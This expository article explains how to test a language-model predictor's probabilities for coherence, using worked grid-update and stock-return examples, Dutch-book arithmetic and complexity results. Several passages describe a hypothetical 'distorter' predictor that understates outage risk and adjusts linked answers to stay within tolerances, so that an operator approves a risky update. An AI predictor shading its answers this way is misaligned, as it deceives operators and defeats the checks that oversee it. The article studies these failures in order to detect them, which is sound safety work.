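# Choosing which sets of linked questions to use when testing a predictor's probabilities for coherence

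## Linked questions and what a coherence test checks

A coherence test checks a forecaster's probabilities without waiting to see how events turn out. The tester asks several questions whose correct answers are logically linked, then checks whether the forecaster's answers could all be right at once. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who assigns the Democratic and Republican parties a 60% chance each of winning the same presidential election. At least one of those numbers must be wrong, whoever wins. Philosophers and statisticians worked out the theory for human beliefs in the first half of the twentieth century, and researchers now apply it to language models and other trained systems that assign probabilities to statements in plain language.

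A *predictor* is a trained model, written Q, that takes a statement y and a context x and returns a number between 0 and 1, written Q(y | x), as the probability that y is true given x. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the output is 0.05. The context can also include a supposition, such as "the operator approves the update". This makes a predictor useful for decisions because it can give the probability of the same outcome under each available choice. The answer to a particular question is usually written with P, as in P(rain) = 0.05.

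### The basic relations

A set of questions whose correct probabilities depend on one another is a *bundle*, and the rule that connects them is a *relation*. Most tests rest on four relations, where A and B stand for any two statements:

- Complement: P(A) + P(not A) = 1.
- Conjunction: P(A and B) is never larger than P(A), nor larger than P(B).
- Product rule: P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B).
- Total probability: P(A) = P(B) × P(A | B) + P(not B) × P(A | not B).

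Paleka and colleagues use ten relations in all. The others include the rule that two wordings of the same question must get the same answer, and the rule that if A implies B, then B is at least as likely as A. They call total probability "expected evidence". They ask the model each question separately, so it is never given a whole bundle at once.

Relations differ a good deal in what they can catch. A predictor that returns 0.5 for every question is useless, yet it satisfies the complement rule (0.5 + 0.5 = 1) and total probability (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5). It also satisfies the conjunction rule, which only forbids "A and B" from being more likely than A or B alone. It violates the product rule, though, because its probabilities for A and for B given A multiply to 0.25, while it returns 0.5 for "A and B".

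### A grid update that fails the test

Suppose that the operator of a power grid has to decide whether to install a software update, and uses a predictor to estimate the risk. The operator's rule is to block any update whose chance of causing an outage exceeds 5%. Asked directly, the predictor returns

P(outage | approve) = 0.01,

and the update goes ahead. A tester then asks three more questions, all on the same supposition that the operator approves. "Fault" means that the new software contains a fault.

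- P(fault | approve) = 0.2
- P(outage | approve, fault) = 0.3
- P(outage | approve, no fault) = 0.02

By total probability, these three answers imply an outage risk of

0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.06 + 0.016 = 0.076.

So the direct answer is 1% and the implied answer is 7.6%, on opposite sides of the 5% line.

The gap between the two sides of a relation is the *residual*. The plain difference between 0.076 and 0.01 is 0.066. For rare events it is better to measure the residual in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are −4.60 for 0.01 and −2.50 for 0.076. The residual is then about 2.1, so the odds differ by a factor of about eight. The same plain difference between 0.500 and 0.566 gives a log-odds residual of only 0.27.

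The test does not establish which answer is wrong, but it narrows the possibilities. The overall risk is a weighted average of the risk with a fault (0.3) and the risk without one (0.02), so it cannot be below both, as the 1% is, whatever the chance of a fault. If only one of the four answers changes, it must be the direct one, which must rise to 0.076. Keeping the 1% requires changing at least two of the others. For example, a fault probability of 0.02 and a no-fault risk of 0.004 would be consistent with it, and those numbers may be more accurate. Until someone finds out which answers are wrong, the operator has good reason not to act on the 1%.

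### Coherence and sure wins

All these relations rest on one standard. We can treat each stated probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and let anyone buy or sell at that price. If the probability of rain is 0.05 and the probability of no rain is 0.90, a bettor can buy both tickets for 95 cents and collect $1 whatever the weather. Stated probabilities are *coherent* exactly when no set of bets against them wins in every outcome, or equivalently, when at least one probability distribution could have produced them all.

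The term "coherence" goes back to Bruno de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* divides the Dutch book result into two halves. The first is that prices that break the axioms of probability always allow a sure win (a "Dutch book"). The second, which Lehman and Kemeny proved independently in 1955, is that prices that obey the axioms never do. This second half has to be stated carefully, for example by limiting it to finitely many bets.

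In the grid example, the winning bets are easy to write down. They are all cancelled and refunded if the operator does not approve the update.

1. The bettor buys a $1 ticket on "outage" for 1 cent.
2. The bettor sells a $1 ticket on "outage" for 30 cents, on the terms that the sale lapses if there is no fault.
3. The bettor sells another $1 ticket on "outage" for 2 cents, on the terms that the sale lapses if there is a fault.

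If an outage comes, the ticket bought in step 1 covers the payout on whichever sold ticket is still in force. The bettor therefore always keeps the difference in price, which is 29 cents if there is a fault and 1 cent if there is none. Buying another ticket that pays 28 cents if there is no fault, at 80% of its face value, makes the profit 6.6 cents in every case. With no stake above $1, no set of bets guarantees more. This is the *arbitrage profit*, the most a bettor can be sure to win per unit staked, and here it equals the difference between 0.076 and 0.01.

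A person with incoherent beliefs can decline to gamble, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and philosophers disagree about whether a merely possible loss makes such beliefs irrational. This dispute matters little for testing a predictor, because the bets are only used to measure incoherence. There is also an argument for coherence that doesn't involve money. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) cites a proof by Leitgeb and Pettigrew that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is closer to the truth. For example, replacing the rain prices of 0.05 and 0.90 with 0.075 and 0.925 lowers the total squared error whether it rains or not.

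In practice a tester needs a tolerance, because a model may return 48% on one run and 50% on the next. Paleka and colleagues do not count that as a serious failure. Their measure of arbitrage profit assumes a market whose prices respond logarithmically, which makes it stricter near 0 and 1. For example, suppose a model answers a question and its negation with the pair (0.5, 0.6) or the pair (0.89, 0.01). Both pairs have sums 0.1 away from 1, but the formula gives about 0.01 for the first, which is the threshold for failure, and about 0.057 for the second.

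### Why anyone wants such tests

Scoring forecasts against what happened, the usual way to judge a forecaster, hardly works for the grid update. If the operator blocks the update, nobody learns whether it would have caused an outage. If the operator approves it and nothing goes wrong, that result was likely whether the probability of an outage was 1% or 7.6%, and telling the two apart would take dozens of comparable updates. Forecasts about distant years are also hard to score, and Paleka and colleagues built a set of 3,000 checks on questions that resolve only in 2028.

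Their results also give some reason to think that coherence and accuracy go together. On questions with known answers, forecasters with smaller violations tended to have better accuracy scores, and the correlation exceeded 0.9 for some relations, including those on conditional probabilities. The models date from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview and others), so the figures are dated, and a correlation across a handful of models of very different strength may be of little use for comparing two strong ones. Adjusting a model's answers to remove violations of chosen relations reduced those violations, but the improvement did not carry over to held-out relations and the forecasts did not become more accurate, so a good score on relations that the developer has already optimised against is weak evidence of coherence elsewhere or of accuracy.

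Coherence tests matter most where a safety argument rests on the predictor itself. The clearest case is Scientist AI, a proposal from LawZero, the research organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its core as a predictor with no goals of its own. Developers train it to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating a broad prior on a fixed body of data. Training must never reward the model for what happens after somebody uses its answers. LawZero explains the reason with the example of a footballer forecasting his own team's match, who can make his forecast come true by predicting defeat and playing badly.

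The predictor then serves as a guardrail. It estimates how much a proposed step would raise the probability of a harm the designers have specified, and surrounding code blocks the step if the increase is too large. In *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), a second component can generate hypotheses and arguments, even misleading ones, because the neutral predictor evaluates them, so the design depends almost entirely on the predictor. The design is still in development, and its safety theorem relies on assumptions about how training selects among possible predictors.

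The predictor is stateless, meaning that each answer depends only on the current query, so it cannot adjust an answer to fit its earlier ones. Bengio and colleagues also accept that in practice it will never represent a perfectly consistent distribution. Small residuals are therefore normal and not alarming on their own.

### Error and distortion

Ordinary errors come from thin data, limited computation or a misread question, but a systematic pattern of errors would be alarming. A *distorter* is a predictor that systematically shifts some answers toward a particular outcome, for instance by understating the risk of an outage whenever approval of an update is at stake. Bengio and colleagues similarly set aside honest, uncoordinated mistakes and focus their argument on predictors that underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries.

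The definition does not require a motive. Fornasiere and colleagues remark that a classifier whose designers artificially give one class double weight already has a preference between outcomes. Systematic deviation alone does not make a predictor a distorter, however. Zhu and Griffiths tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models, all now old, on 24 pairs of events and found regular deviations from the rules of probability much like those of human subjects. One explanation they discuss is that the models pull every answer toward 0.5. Such a pull raises the stated probability of a rare outage and lowers that of a near-certain one, whereas a distorter favours a particular event.

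One bundle cannot show which source produced the residual of 2.1, though a run of bundles in which the direct answer always errs toward "no outage" would be strong evidence against ordinary error. A predictor that distorted its answers more carefully would leave a much smaller residual. Suppose that the honest answers are 0.076 for an outage overall, 0.2 for a fault, 0.3 for an outage with a fault and 0.02 for an outage without one. If the predictor halves the odds in all three outage answers, as double weight on "no outage" in training would tend to make it do, the overall risk falls to about 0.040 and the two conditional risks to about 0.176 and 0.010, while the fault probability stays at 0.2. Total probability now implies 0.043 against a direct answer of 0.040, a log-odds residual of 0.1, which most tolerances would let through. Yet the stated risk has dropped below 5%, so the operator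 approves. If the fault probability also fell from 0.2 to about 0.177, the residual would vanish even though all four answers were wrong.

That last adjustment can create new inconsistencies, because the chance of a fault is also related to the results of the code review, the record of earlier updates from the same supplier, and what engineers would expect to see in the test logs. A distorter that shifts one answer has to shift the related answers to match or leave a residual somewhere. Whether a tester finds that residual depends on which bundles the tester asks about, and nobody can ask about all of them because the number of possible relations grows exponentially with the number of statements. The tester therefore has to choose bundles, whether by drawing at random, following a systematic design, searching for failures, or concentrating on the answers that a decision such as the operator's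 depends on, and then judge how much confidence a clean result deserves.

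## How many relations there are, and when small bundles are enough

Each new statement triples the number of questions a tester could ask. Suppose a tester has n yes/no statements about the grid update, all conditional on the operator approving it, such as "the software contains a fault", "the code review came back clean" and "an outage follows". An *atom* specifies whether each statement is true or false. Atoms are the finest outcomes the questions can distinguish, and n statements have 2^n of them. Most questions are less specific. A conjunction can include each statement, its negation or neither, so there are 3^n conjunctions, counting the empty one, which has probability 1.

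If a conjunction c leaves out the statement z, then

P(c) = P(c and z) + P(c and not z).

This is the law of total probability again, written with conjunctions instead of products. In the grid example, P(outage) must equal P(outage and fault) + P(outage and no fault). There are n ways to choose z and 3^(n−1) conjunctions of the remaining statements, so there are n × 3^(n−1) of these splitting relations.

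Many splitting relations are redundant. The two statements "fault" and "outage" have six, and any five imply the sixth. For larger n, a tester can keep one relation for each conjunction that leaves out at least one statement, such as the relation that splits on the first missing statement. Splitting repeatedly shows that, for every conjunction c, P(c) equals the sum of the probabilities of the atoms inside c. The other splitting relations then follow, because the atoms inside c are those inside "c and z" together with those inside "c and not z". Of the 3^n conjunctions, 2^n are atoms and leave nothing out, so 3^n − 2^n relations are enough, along with the rule that the empty conjunction has probability 1. A smaller set is not enough, because the probabilities of the 2^n atoms can vary freely and each equation fixes at most one answer.

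| Statements | Atoms | Conjunctions | Splitting relations | Relations that imply the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 32 | 243 | 405 | 211 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 196,830 | 58,025 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3.5 × 10^9 | 2.3 × 10^10 | 3.5 × 10^9 |

Dropping the redundant relations cuts their number by a factor of about n/3, but the number left still grows exponentially. At a thousand answers a second, a predictor would need 40 days to answer every conjunction of 20 statements and their negations, and about 6,500 years for 30. There are even more conditional questions. In P(d | c), each statement can be asserted or denied in c, asserted or denied in d, or absent, which gives 5^n questions, or nearly ten million for ten statements.

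Some models take exactly these conjunctions as input. In *Generative Marginalization Models*, Liu, Ramadge and Adams (2023) trained a network that returns the probability of any partial assignment in one pass, with a special symbol for each variable left out. A second network supplies conditional probabilities, so the training constraints take the form of the product rule. For D variables with K values each, they count K^D × D! × D × K constraints, or about 74 billion for ten yes/no variables. Only 393,660 of these are distinct, because the count repeats the same constraints across different orderings of the variables. Liu and colleagues train on a random sample of the constraints. They expect the relations to hold only approximately afterwards, and rescale the model's probabilities before drawing samples from it.

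A splitting relation links only three answers, so bundles of three would be enough to establish complete coherence if a tester could ask about every conjunction. In practice, testers ask a few dozen or a few thousand questions, and some of the conjunctions needed to connect these small relations are missing. A tester therefore has to check all the available answers together or find out when checking them in small groups gives the same result.

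### Checking a small panel exactly

For a small *panel*, the full list of questions the tester has asked, a single calculation covers every relation at once. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used it on forecasts of stock returns and found that incoherence was common. They divide a stock's next daily return into four bins, the atoms, with edges at −1, 0 and 1 times its recent standard deviation. Any set of bins is an event, so there are 2^4 − 2 = 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The four bin probabilities sum to 1, so three numbers determine all 14 answers, and coherent answers must satisfy 14 − 3 = 11 independent equations.

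The logic of the panel goes into a matrix M with a row for each event and a column for each atom. The entry M_ij is 1 if event i happens in atom j, and 0 otherwise. Let p_i be the predictor's probability for event i and b_i the bettor's stake on it, negative for a sale. The arbitrage profit is then

max over b of [ min over atoms j of Σ_i b_i (M_ij − p_i) ], with Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1.

The sum is the bettor's net gain if atom j occurs, the minimum is the gain under the worst atom for the bettor, and the maximum is the worst-case gain from the best set of bets. This is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly when the matrix is small.

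The same number also measures how far the answers are from coherence. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the arbitrage profit equals

min over π of [ max over events i of |(Mπ)_i − p_i| ],

where π ranges over all probability distributions on the atoms. In words, it is the smallest amount d such that moving no answer by more than d can make the whole panel coherent. The proof is short. Once the bets are fixed, the worst atom is as bad for the bettor as the worst distribution over atoms, because the average of several results is never below the lowest of them. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then allows the order of the two choices to be reversed, so that the distribution comes first and the bettor responds to it. A bettor who knows the distribution should put the whole stake on the answer with the largest error, and the expected gain is exactly that error.

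Andrews and Sarkar give an example in which a model assigned probability 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two sum to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third. A bettor who buys a third of a unit on each narrow event and sells a third on the wide one earns 0.0111 whatever the return is. Raising each narrow probability by the same 0.0111 and lowering the wide one by 0.0111 closes the gap.

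In the grid example, suppose the predictor is asked directly about the conjunctions and returns the products of its earlier answers: 0.06 for "fault and outage" and 0.016 for "no fault and outage", against 0.01 for "outage". The best bets use only two of these answers. Buying "outage" at 1 cent and selling "fault and outage" at 6 cents guarantees 5 cents on two dollars of stakes, or 2.5 cents per dollar staked. (The 6.6 cents in the previous section came from allowing up to $1 on every bet, whereas here the stakes may total at most $1.) In the nearest coherent answers, "outage" and "fault and outage" are both 0.035 and "no fault and outage" is 0.

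Rounding to four decimals moves each answer by at most 0.00005, so by this equality it can't create a profit larger than that. Andrews and Sarkar use this limit to show that rounding does not explain their results. Adding questions never lowers the profit, because the bettor can ignore the new ones, so the profit on any part of a panel is a lower bound on the profit for the whole panel.

### Why the exact check does not scale

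The matrix needs a column for every atom, about a million for 20 unconstrained statements and about a billion for 30. A cleverer method might avoid writing them all out, but the general problem is still hard. This problem, called probabilistic satisfiability, is to decide whether any distribution fits a list of logical statements with a probability for each. Nils Nilsson proposed it, and Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (1988) that it is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the list.

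Checking coherence is hard because, when every stated probability is 1, it means deciding whether all the statements can be true together, which is the standard NP-complete problem. It stays hard even when each statement is an "or" of at most two simple claims, although deciding whether such statements can all be true together is easy.

The proof uses map colouring. For each region the tester has three statements, "red", "green" and "blue", each with probability 1/3. Other statements, each with probability 1, rule out two colours for the same region and the same colour for neighbouring regions. If some distribution fits all these numbers, every atom with positive probability is a legal colouring of the map. Conversely, rotating the colours of a legal colouring gives two more, and giving each of the three weight 1/3 produces exactly the stated probabilities. Deciding whether the answers are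 coherent is therefore as hard as deciding whether three colours are enough for the map (strictly, for any network of regions and borders). Georgakopoulos and colleagues extend the result to lists that combine probabilities of single statements with conditional ones, the kind of question asked about the grid update.

Coherent answers have a short proof of coherence, though it can be hard to find. If m answers are coherent, some distribution over at most m + 1 atoms produces them, and anyone given that distribution can check it with simple arithmetic. *Column generation* looks for such a distribution without listing all the atoms. In *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019), the program starts with a small square matrix, some of whose columns may stand for logically impossible outcomes, and penalizes any probability on those. It then adds columns for possible outcomes one at a time to reduce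 the penalty, and the answers are coherent if the penalty reaches zero. Choosing the next column is the difficult step. Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that a modest number of rounds is enough if each round solves one hard search problem, which amounts to finding the atom in which a proposed set of bets does worst.

NP-completeness concerns worst cases, and ordinary software can handle panels with a few hundred atoms, or even a million. For small panels, the limit is usually the number of questions. For large panels, testers commonly check many small bundles separately, as Paleka and colleagues did with their ten relations.

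*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), an unrefereed preprint, shows that if a bettor can combine bets on only k logically linked statements at a time, the largest guaranteed profit equals the largest distance from coherence within any such group of k. This profit never falls as k grows, and it reaches the full arbitrage profit when k covers every statement. For a fixed k, the time needed for this check grows polynomially with the number of statements. The mathematics is standard, as Dragonevskiy acknowledges. The result leaves open how much incoherence can remain when every small group passes.

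### Failures that only the full set reveals

Suppose an outage has followed the update and exactly one of N substations tripped first. A predictor gives each substation a probability of 1/(N − 1). Any N − 1 of these probabilities sum to 1, and fewer sum to less, so every bundle that leaves out at least one substation is coherent. All N sum to N/(N − 1), which is more than 1, so the full panel is incoherent. For any bundle size, there is a larger N for which every bundle of that size passes but the full panel fails.

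The distance to coherence is small, though. Lowering every answer from 1/(N − 1) to 1/N makes the panel coherent, a change of 1/(N(N − 1)) in each answer. No smaller change per answer works, because the total is too high by 1/(N − 1) and there are only N answers to share the correction. The distance is 1/6 for three substations, about 0.011 for ten, and about 0.0026 for twenty. A tester whose tolerance is one percentage point per answer would accept the twenty-substation panel even when checking all twenty answers together.

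Small distances per answer can still matter to the operator. Suppose the predictor gives a risk of 0.023 for an outage and 0.0038 for an outage that starts at each of twenty substations. The twenty risks sum to 0.076, which would block the update, while the direct answer of 0.023 would allow it. Any six of the twenty sum to 0.0228, so no bundle of the direct answer and up to six others fails. Across the whole panel, the distance to coherence is 0.053 / 21, so a repair moves each answer by about 0.0025. That would pass as noise under a tolerance set in plain differences. In log-odds, the same repair moves each of the twenty small answers by about 1.1, or a factor of three in the odds.

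Large incoherence always shows up in some bundle of limited size. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, proved that a player in a large zero-sum game has a nearly optimal strategy that mixes a number of moves proportional to the logarithm of the number open to the opponent. The bettor is playing such a game, choosing a question and a side while the opponent chooses an atom. With gains between −1 and 1, the theorem implies that if the whole panel allows a guaranteed profit of g, some bundle of about 2 ln(number of atoms) / g² questions also allows a guaranteed profit. For 20 statements, which have 3.5 billion conjunctions, that is about 700 questions when g = 0.2 and about 11,000 when g = 0.05.

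This guarantee covers the worst case, and the failing bundle is often much smaller. It also shows only that such a bundle exists, without identifying which 700 questions to ask.

### When agreement on the overlaps is enough

Small bundles are exactly enough for a large class of panels. Suppose that the tester asks about statements in small groups and collects a complete table for each group, with a probability for every combination of true and false. Two tables agree if they give the same probabilities for the statements they share. Vorob'ev (1962), in *Consistent Families of Measures and Their Extensions*, proved that every set of agreeing tables has a joint distribution that reproduces all of them if and only if the groups overlap in a pattern he called regular.

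Atserias and Kolaitis (2020), in *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*, prove that regular patterns are the same as *acyclic* ones, a notion that database researchers had arrived at separately in 1983 when they asked when tables of records can be combined into one. A pattern is acyclic if repeating two steps eventually removes everything:

1. Strike out any statement that appears in only one group.
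2. Strike out any group that lies entirely inside another.

Three of the groups in the grid example are {review, fault}, {fault, test log} and {fault, outage}. "Review", "test log" and "outage" each appear in only one group, so the tester strikes them out, leaving three copies of {fault}. The tester removes two copies because they are contained in the third, then strikes out "fault", which now appears in only one group. Nothing is left, so the pattern is acyclic. This means that if the three tables give the same probability of a fault, some joint distribution fits all three.

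For the groups {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}, every statement appears in two groups and no group lies inside another, so neither step can start. In the substation example with N = 3, let A, B and C be the statements that each of the three substations tripped first, with probability 1/2 each and no two true together. In the table for A and B, "only A" and "only B" each get 1/2, and "both" and "neither" get 0. The other two tables look the same, and all three agree on the single probabilities. In each table, exactly one of the two statements is true. But among any three statements two must have the same truth value, so no atom fits all three tables and no joint distribution matches them.

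In a story by the mathematician Ernst Specker, a seer sets out three closed boxes, and whichever two a suitor opens, one is full and the other empty. Any one pair of boxes could be filled this way, but no fixed arrangement of all three would give this result for every pair. *Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (2010) analyses the story's bearing on quantum mechanics.

Answers to a cyclic pattern of bundles can still be coherent, and an honest predictor's answers to {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C} normally would be. But Vorob'ev's result shows that coherence isn't guaranteed for any cyclic pattern, and Atserias and Kolaitis give a construction that produces a counterexample for each one. For a loop of pairs, the construction uses parity. Suppose ten substations form a ring, and the predictor gives each one a 50% chance of losing power. For nine of the ten neighbouring pairs, it is certain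 that both will lose power or neither will. For the last pair, which joins the tenth substation to the first, it is certain that exactly one will. The first nine answers imply that all ten substations have the same fate, which contradicts the last answer.

Any nine of the ten pairs form a chain, which has no cycle, so they are coherent. As with the exclusive events, only the complete set fails, but the failure is much larger. With ten questions of the form "does exactly one of these two lose power?", the panel's distance to coherence is 1/10, against about 0.011 for ten exclusive events. The chance that the first and last substations differ cannot exceed the sum of the chances that neighbours along the chain differ, and the complete set breaks this requirement. If the predictor gave 2% for each of the nine neighbouring pairs, anything above 18% for the closing pair would be incoherent.

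A tester can catch the incoherence in the ring with small bundles by asking more questions. The appendix to *Necessary and sufficient condition for contextuality from incompatibility* (2018) states Vorob'ev's theorem for graphs in which a line joins any two statements that appear together in some group. The guarantee holds when every loop of four or more statements has a shortcut, a line between two statements that are not neighbours on the loop. In the ring, the tester adds seven questions that compare the first substation with each of the third through ninth. These divide the ring into eight triangles that overlap in an acyclic pattern, so at least one triangle must fail, whatever the predictor answers to the new questions.

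Tolerances weaken this. The predictor could give a probability of 0.125 that the first and third substations differ, 0.25 that the first and fourth differ, and so on up to 0.875 for the first and ninth. Each triangle is then off by 0.125, or about 0.042 per answer when the correction is spread over its three answers. A tester who allows 0.05 per answer would pass all eight triangles, although the whole panel is at least 0.1 away from coherence. So when the bundles are linked, it is worth running the linear program on the whole panel as well as on each bundle.

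### What a known structure saves

When the overlaps are acyclic, building the joint distribution is simple, as *Indistinguishability of causal relations from limited marginals* (2016) explains. The groups can be put in an order such that the overlap between each new group and everything before it lies inside one earlier group. The joint distribution then grows by one group at a time. In the grid example it is

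P(review, fault) × P(test log | fault) × P(outage | fault),

which gives probabilities for all 16 atoms from three tables of four entries each.

Checking small groups saves more work as the number of statements grows. Suppose a tester arranges 20 statements in a chain and asks for the probability of each statement and of each neighbouring pair occurring together. The 39 answers are coherent exactly when each of the 19 pairs is coherent on its own, so 19 trivial checks replace a linear program with over a million columns. With larger groups, the work grows exponentially with the size of the largest group but only linearly with the number of groups. Georgakopoulos and colleagues found that probabilistic satisfiability likewise takes polynomial time if every statement links at most two variables and the links contain no loops.

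So far, this only reduces the work of checking the questions the tester chose to ask. A coherent chain of 39 answers doesn't determine what the predictor would answer about the first and twentieth statements together, because many joint distributions fit the same tables. A known dependence structure narrows them down to one. Vorob'ev (1963), in *Markov Measures and Markov Extensions*, proved that when the overlaps are acyclic, exactly one joint distribution both fits the tables and respects the independences that the pattern implies. In the grid example, the independence would be that once we know whether there is a fault, the review gives no further information about an outage.

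Some numbers show how much this adds. Take the earlier grid answers (0.2 for a fault, 0.3 for an outage with one and 0.02 without), and suppose that the review comes back clean for half of faulty updates and 90% of sound ones, which makes it clean 82% of the time. Without any independence assumption, the chance of an outage after a clean review could be anything from 0 to 9.3%. If the review matters only through the fault, it must be

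(0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.02) / 0.82 = 0.0444 / 0.82 = 5.4%.

The tester can ask the predictor for this number and compare its answer with the calculated value. The same method gives an expected answer for a combination of any number of the statements, using only the small tables.

The gain depends on the independence actually holding. Suppose a predictor gives all the answers above but also puts the chance of an outage at 0 when a faulty update has passed review, and at 0.6 when it has failed. These average to 0.3, so every table stays the same. The risk of an outage after a clean review drops to 0.0144 / 0.82, or 1.8%, and an operator who installs only updates with clean reviews would go ahead. All of these answers are coherent, so a tester needs other knowledge to call the 1.8% an error, such as knowing from the engineering that a clean review does not make an existing fault less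 dangerous.

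## Building the pool of candidate bundles

A tester has to turn the relations above into plain-language questions and build a *pool* of candidate bundles to choose from, larger than the budget allows them to ask. Building the pool means picking base statements and relations, writing the linked questions, checking that the logical link holds, settling the wording, and putting each question to the predictor in its own session. A mistake at any of these steps can make a coherent predictor fail or let an incoherent one pass.

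Paleka and colleagues built their pool by having a language model generate bundles from forecasting questions. Andrews and Sarkar fixed a panel of events about stock returns in advance. For *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) wrote short case files from which a model has to infer a hidden cause.

### Choosing base statements

Paleka and colleagues collected more than 500 recently resolved questions from Metaculus and Manifold, two forecasting websites, and had language models write others from news articles and lists of topics. Each question has a title, exact criteria for a yes answer, and a date. GPT-4o then discarded questions that had vague criteria, had a title that did not match the criteria, or were not based on a real event. Only 242 of the website questions passed, although people had already been forecasting on all of them.

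Vague statements produce residuals that don't reflect incoherence. If the tester leaves "outage" undefined, a predictor might count brief local interruptions when asked about the overall risk but only large failures when asked about faulty software. The bundle then fails even though each answer is right for the meaning the predictor used. To prevent this, every question can repeat the same definition, such as "at least 1,000 customers lose power for more than five minutes within 24 hours of installation".

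The supposition that the operator approves the update is also ambiguous. It can mean that the update is installed regardless of the evidence, or it can be evidence that the update passed review, because an operator mostly approves updates that did. With the earlier review numbers, the outage risk is 7.6% if approval carries no information and 5.4% if it implies a clean review. A predictor that switched between these readings within one bundle would produce a log-odds residual of about 0.36.

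Potash reports two models making this switch. In one item, technicians had charged some batteries slowly and others fast, and 71% of the slowly charged ones came from an older production line where slow charging worked well. The models had to give the share of all batteries that would keep their capacity if every battery were charged slowly, regardless of production line. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 0.6735, the share among the batteries that technicians had charged slowly, even though its answers to the component questions were all correct and implied 0.605. GLM 5.3 made the same mistake about fast charging on the same item. These were the only such errors in the test, but they happened although the question spelled out the intended reading.

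Statements also have to be relevant to each other. Paleka and colleagues wanted to avoid questions such as whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%. They had a model score 2,000 combinations for relevance and kept the best 200 for each relation. Irrelevant pairs waste questions. If B has no bearing on A, a predictor can return the same number for P(A), P(A | B) and P(A | not B), and total probability holds whatever that number is. Potash generated the cases from known probabilities, so could apply a stricter rule, keeping only those where the hidden cause changes the correct answer by at least 10 to 15 percentage points. A tester who doesn't know the correct answers could filter on the predictor's own answers instead, but then the predictor would influence which bundles it is tested on.

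For a decision like the operator's, the pool can start from a single question. Paleka and colleagues sketch a version of their pipeline in which a model takes one source question and writes related ones about its prerequisites, consequences and alternatives. The program removes near-duplicates and combines the rest with the source question. For the grid update, the related questions might be whether the code review missed a fault, whether the supplier's last update caused an outage, and whether the backup controller takes over within a minute.

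### Writing the questions and checking the links

Negating a question is usually simple, but combining two is harder. "Will P happen or will Q happen?" sounds like a request to pick one, so Paleka and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to list the two events as (a) and (b) and ask whether either will occur. The predictor never receives the base questions, so the combined question must include every detail of both. It also needs the right date, which they calculated by rule, for example by taking the later of the two original dates. Dates are easy to get wrong in the grid example. If the direct question covers the first 24 hours after installation and the conditional questions cover the first week, the implied risk will exceed the direct answer even for a coherent predictor.

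The next danger is a false link, where the tester wrongly believes that two statements are logically connected. Suppose the software has a new module and an old one, and the tester assumes that the chance of a fault is the sum of the two modules' chances. A predictor that returns 0.15 for the new module, 0.07 for the old one and 0.2 for a fault in either would fail this check. But both modules can be faulty at once, and the three answers are coherent if the probability of that is 0.02.

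Paleka and colleagues used another call to GPT-4o to reject bundles whose links did not hold. Their instructions include examples of links that hold and links that don't. If at least half of the world's people live in Asia in 2050, it doesn't follow that Asia has at least 3 billion residents, because the inference assumes the size of the world's population. An epidemic defined by more than 15 infections per 100,000 people does imply one defined by more than 10. The instructions also list "a computer can receive emails" as implying "a computer is connected to the internet", although a computer on a closed office network can receive emails too.

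In that pipeline the same model both wrote and checked the bundles, so it may have missed some of its own errors. Potash used models from two companies. The process started with 1,500 claims from HoVer, a dataset of claims that take several steps to verify. Gemini 3.8 Flash split each suitable claim into independent parts, and a second Gemini pass audited the result. Claude then rejected 59 of the 908 claims that passed, or about 6.5%.

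False links distort the results more when the predictor is better. Suppose 2% of the bundles in a pool of 1,000 contain a false link, and each of these produces a failure. If the predictor violates 40% of the genuine relations, the 20 spurious failures are few compared with the nearly 400 real ones. If it violates 1%, there are about 10 real failures, so two thirds of the reported failures come from false links. When the predictor is strong, testers should check every failure by hand before counting it.

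A tester can also choose statements whose links hold by construction, like the return bins in Andrews and Sarkar's panel. For the grid, the tester could divide the size of an outage into four ranges, from no customers affected to more than 100,000. The ranges and their combinations give 14 events with equally certain links. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) uses a similar method with text. Its items have three possible labels, such as whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and every question repeats that exactly one label applies. This approach makes the test narrower, because many of the statements that matter to the operator do not come in neat ranges.

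When the links between questions are certain, even small gaps can be attributed to the model. Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates from late 2025 and two stocks for each date, for 100 stock-days. Each model received the stock's previous 60 daily returns, without the company's name, and answered the 14 questions about the next day. Across 15 models, the average arbitrage profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. Because the profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent answers, Mistral Small 3.2 would on average have to change at least one answer per panel by 20 percentage points. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores (the mean squared error of the probabilities) from 0.197 to 0.216. The models still ranked similarly on coherence and accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

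### Answers near 0 or 1 and conditions that rarely hold

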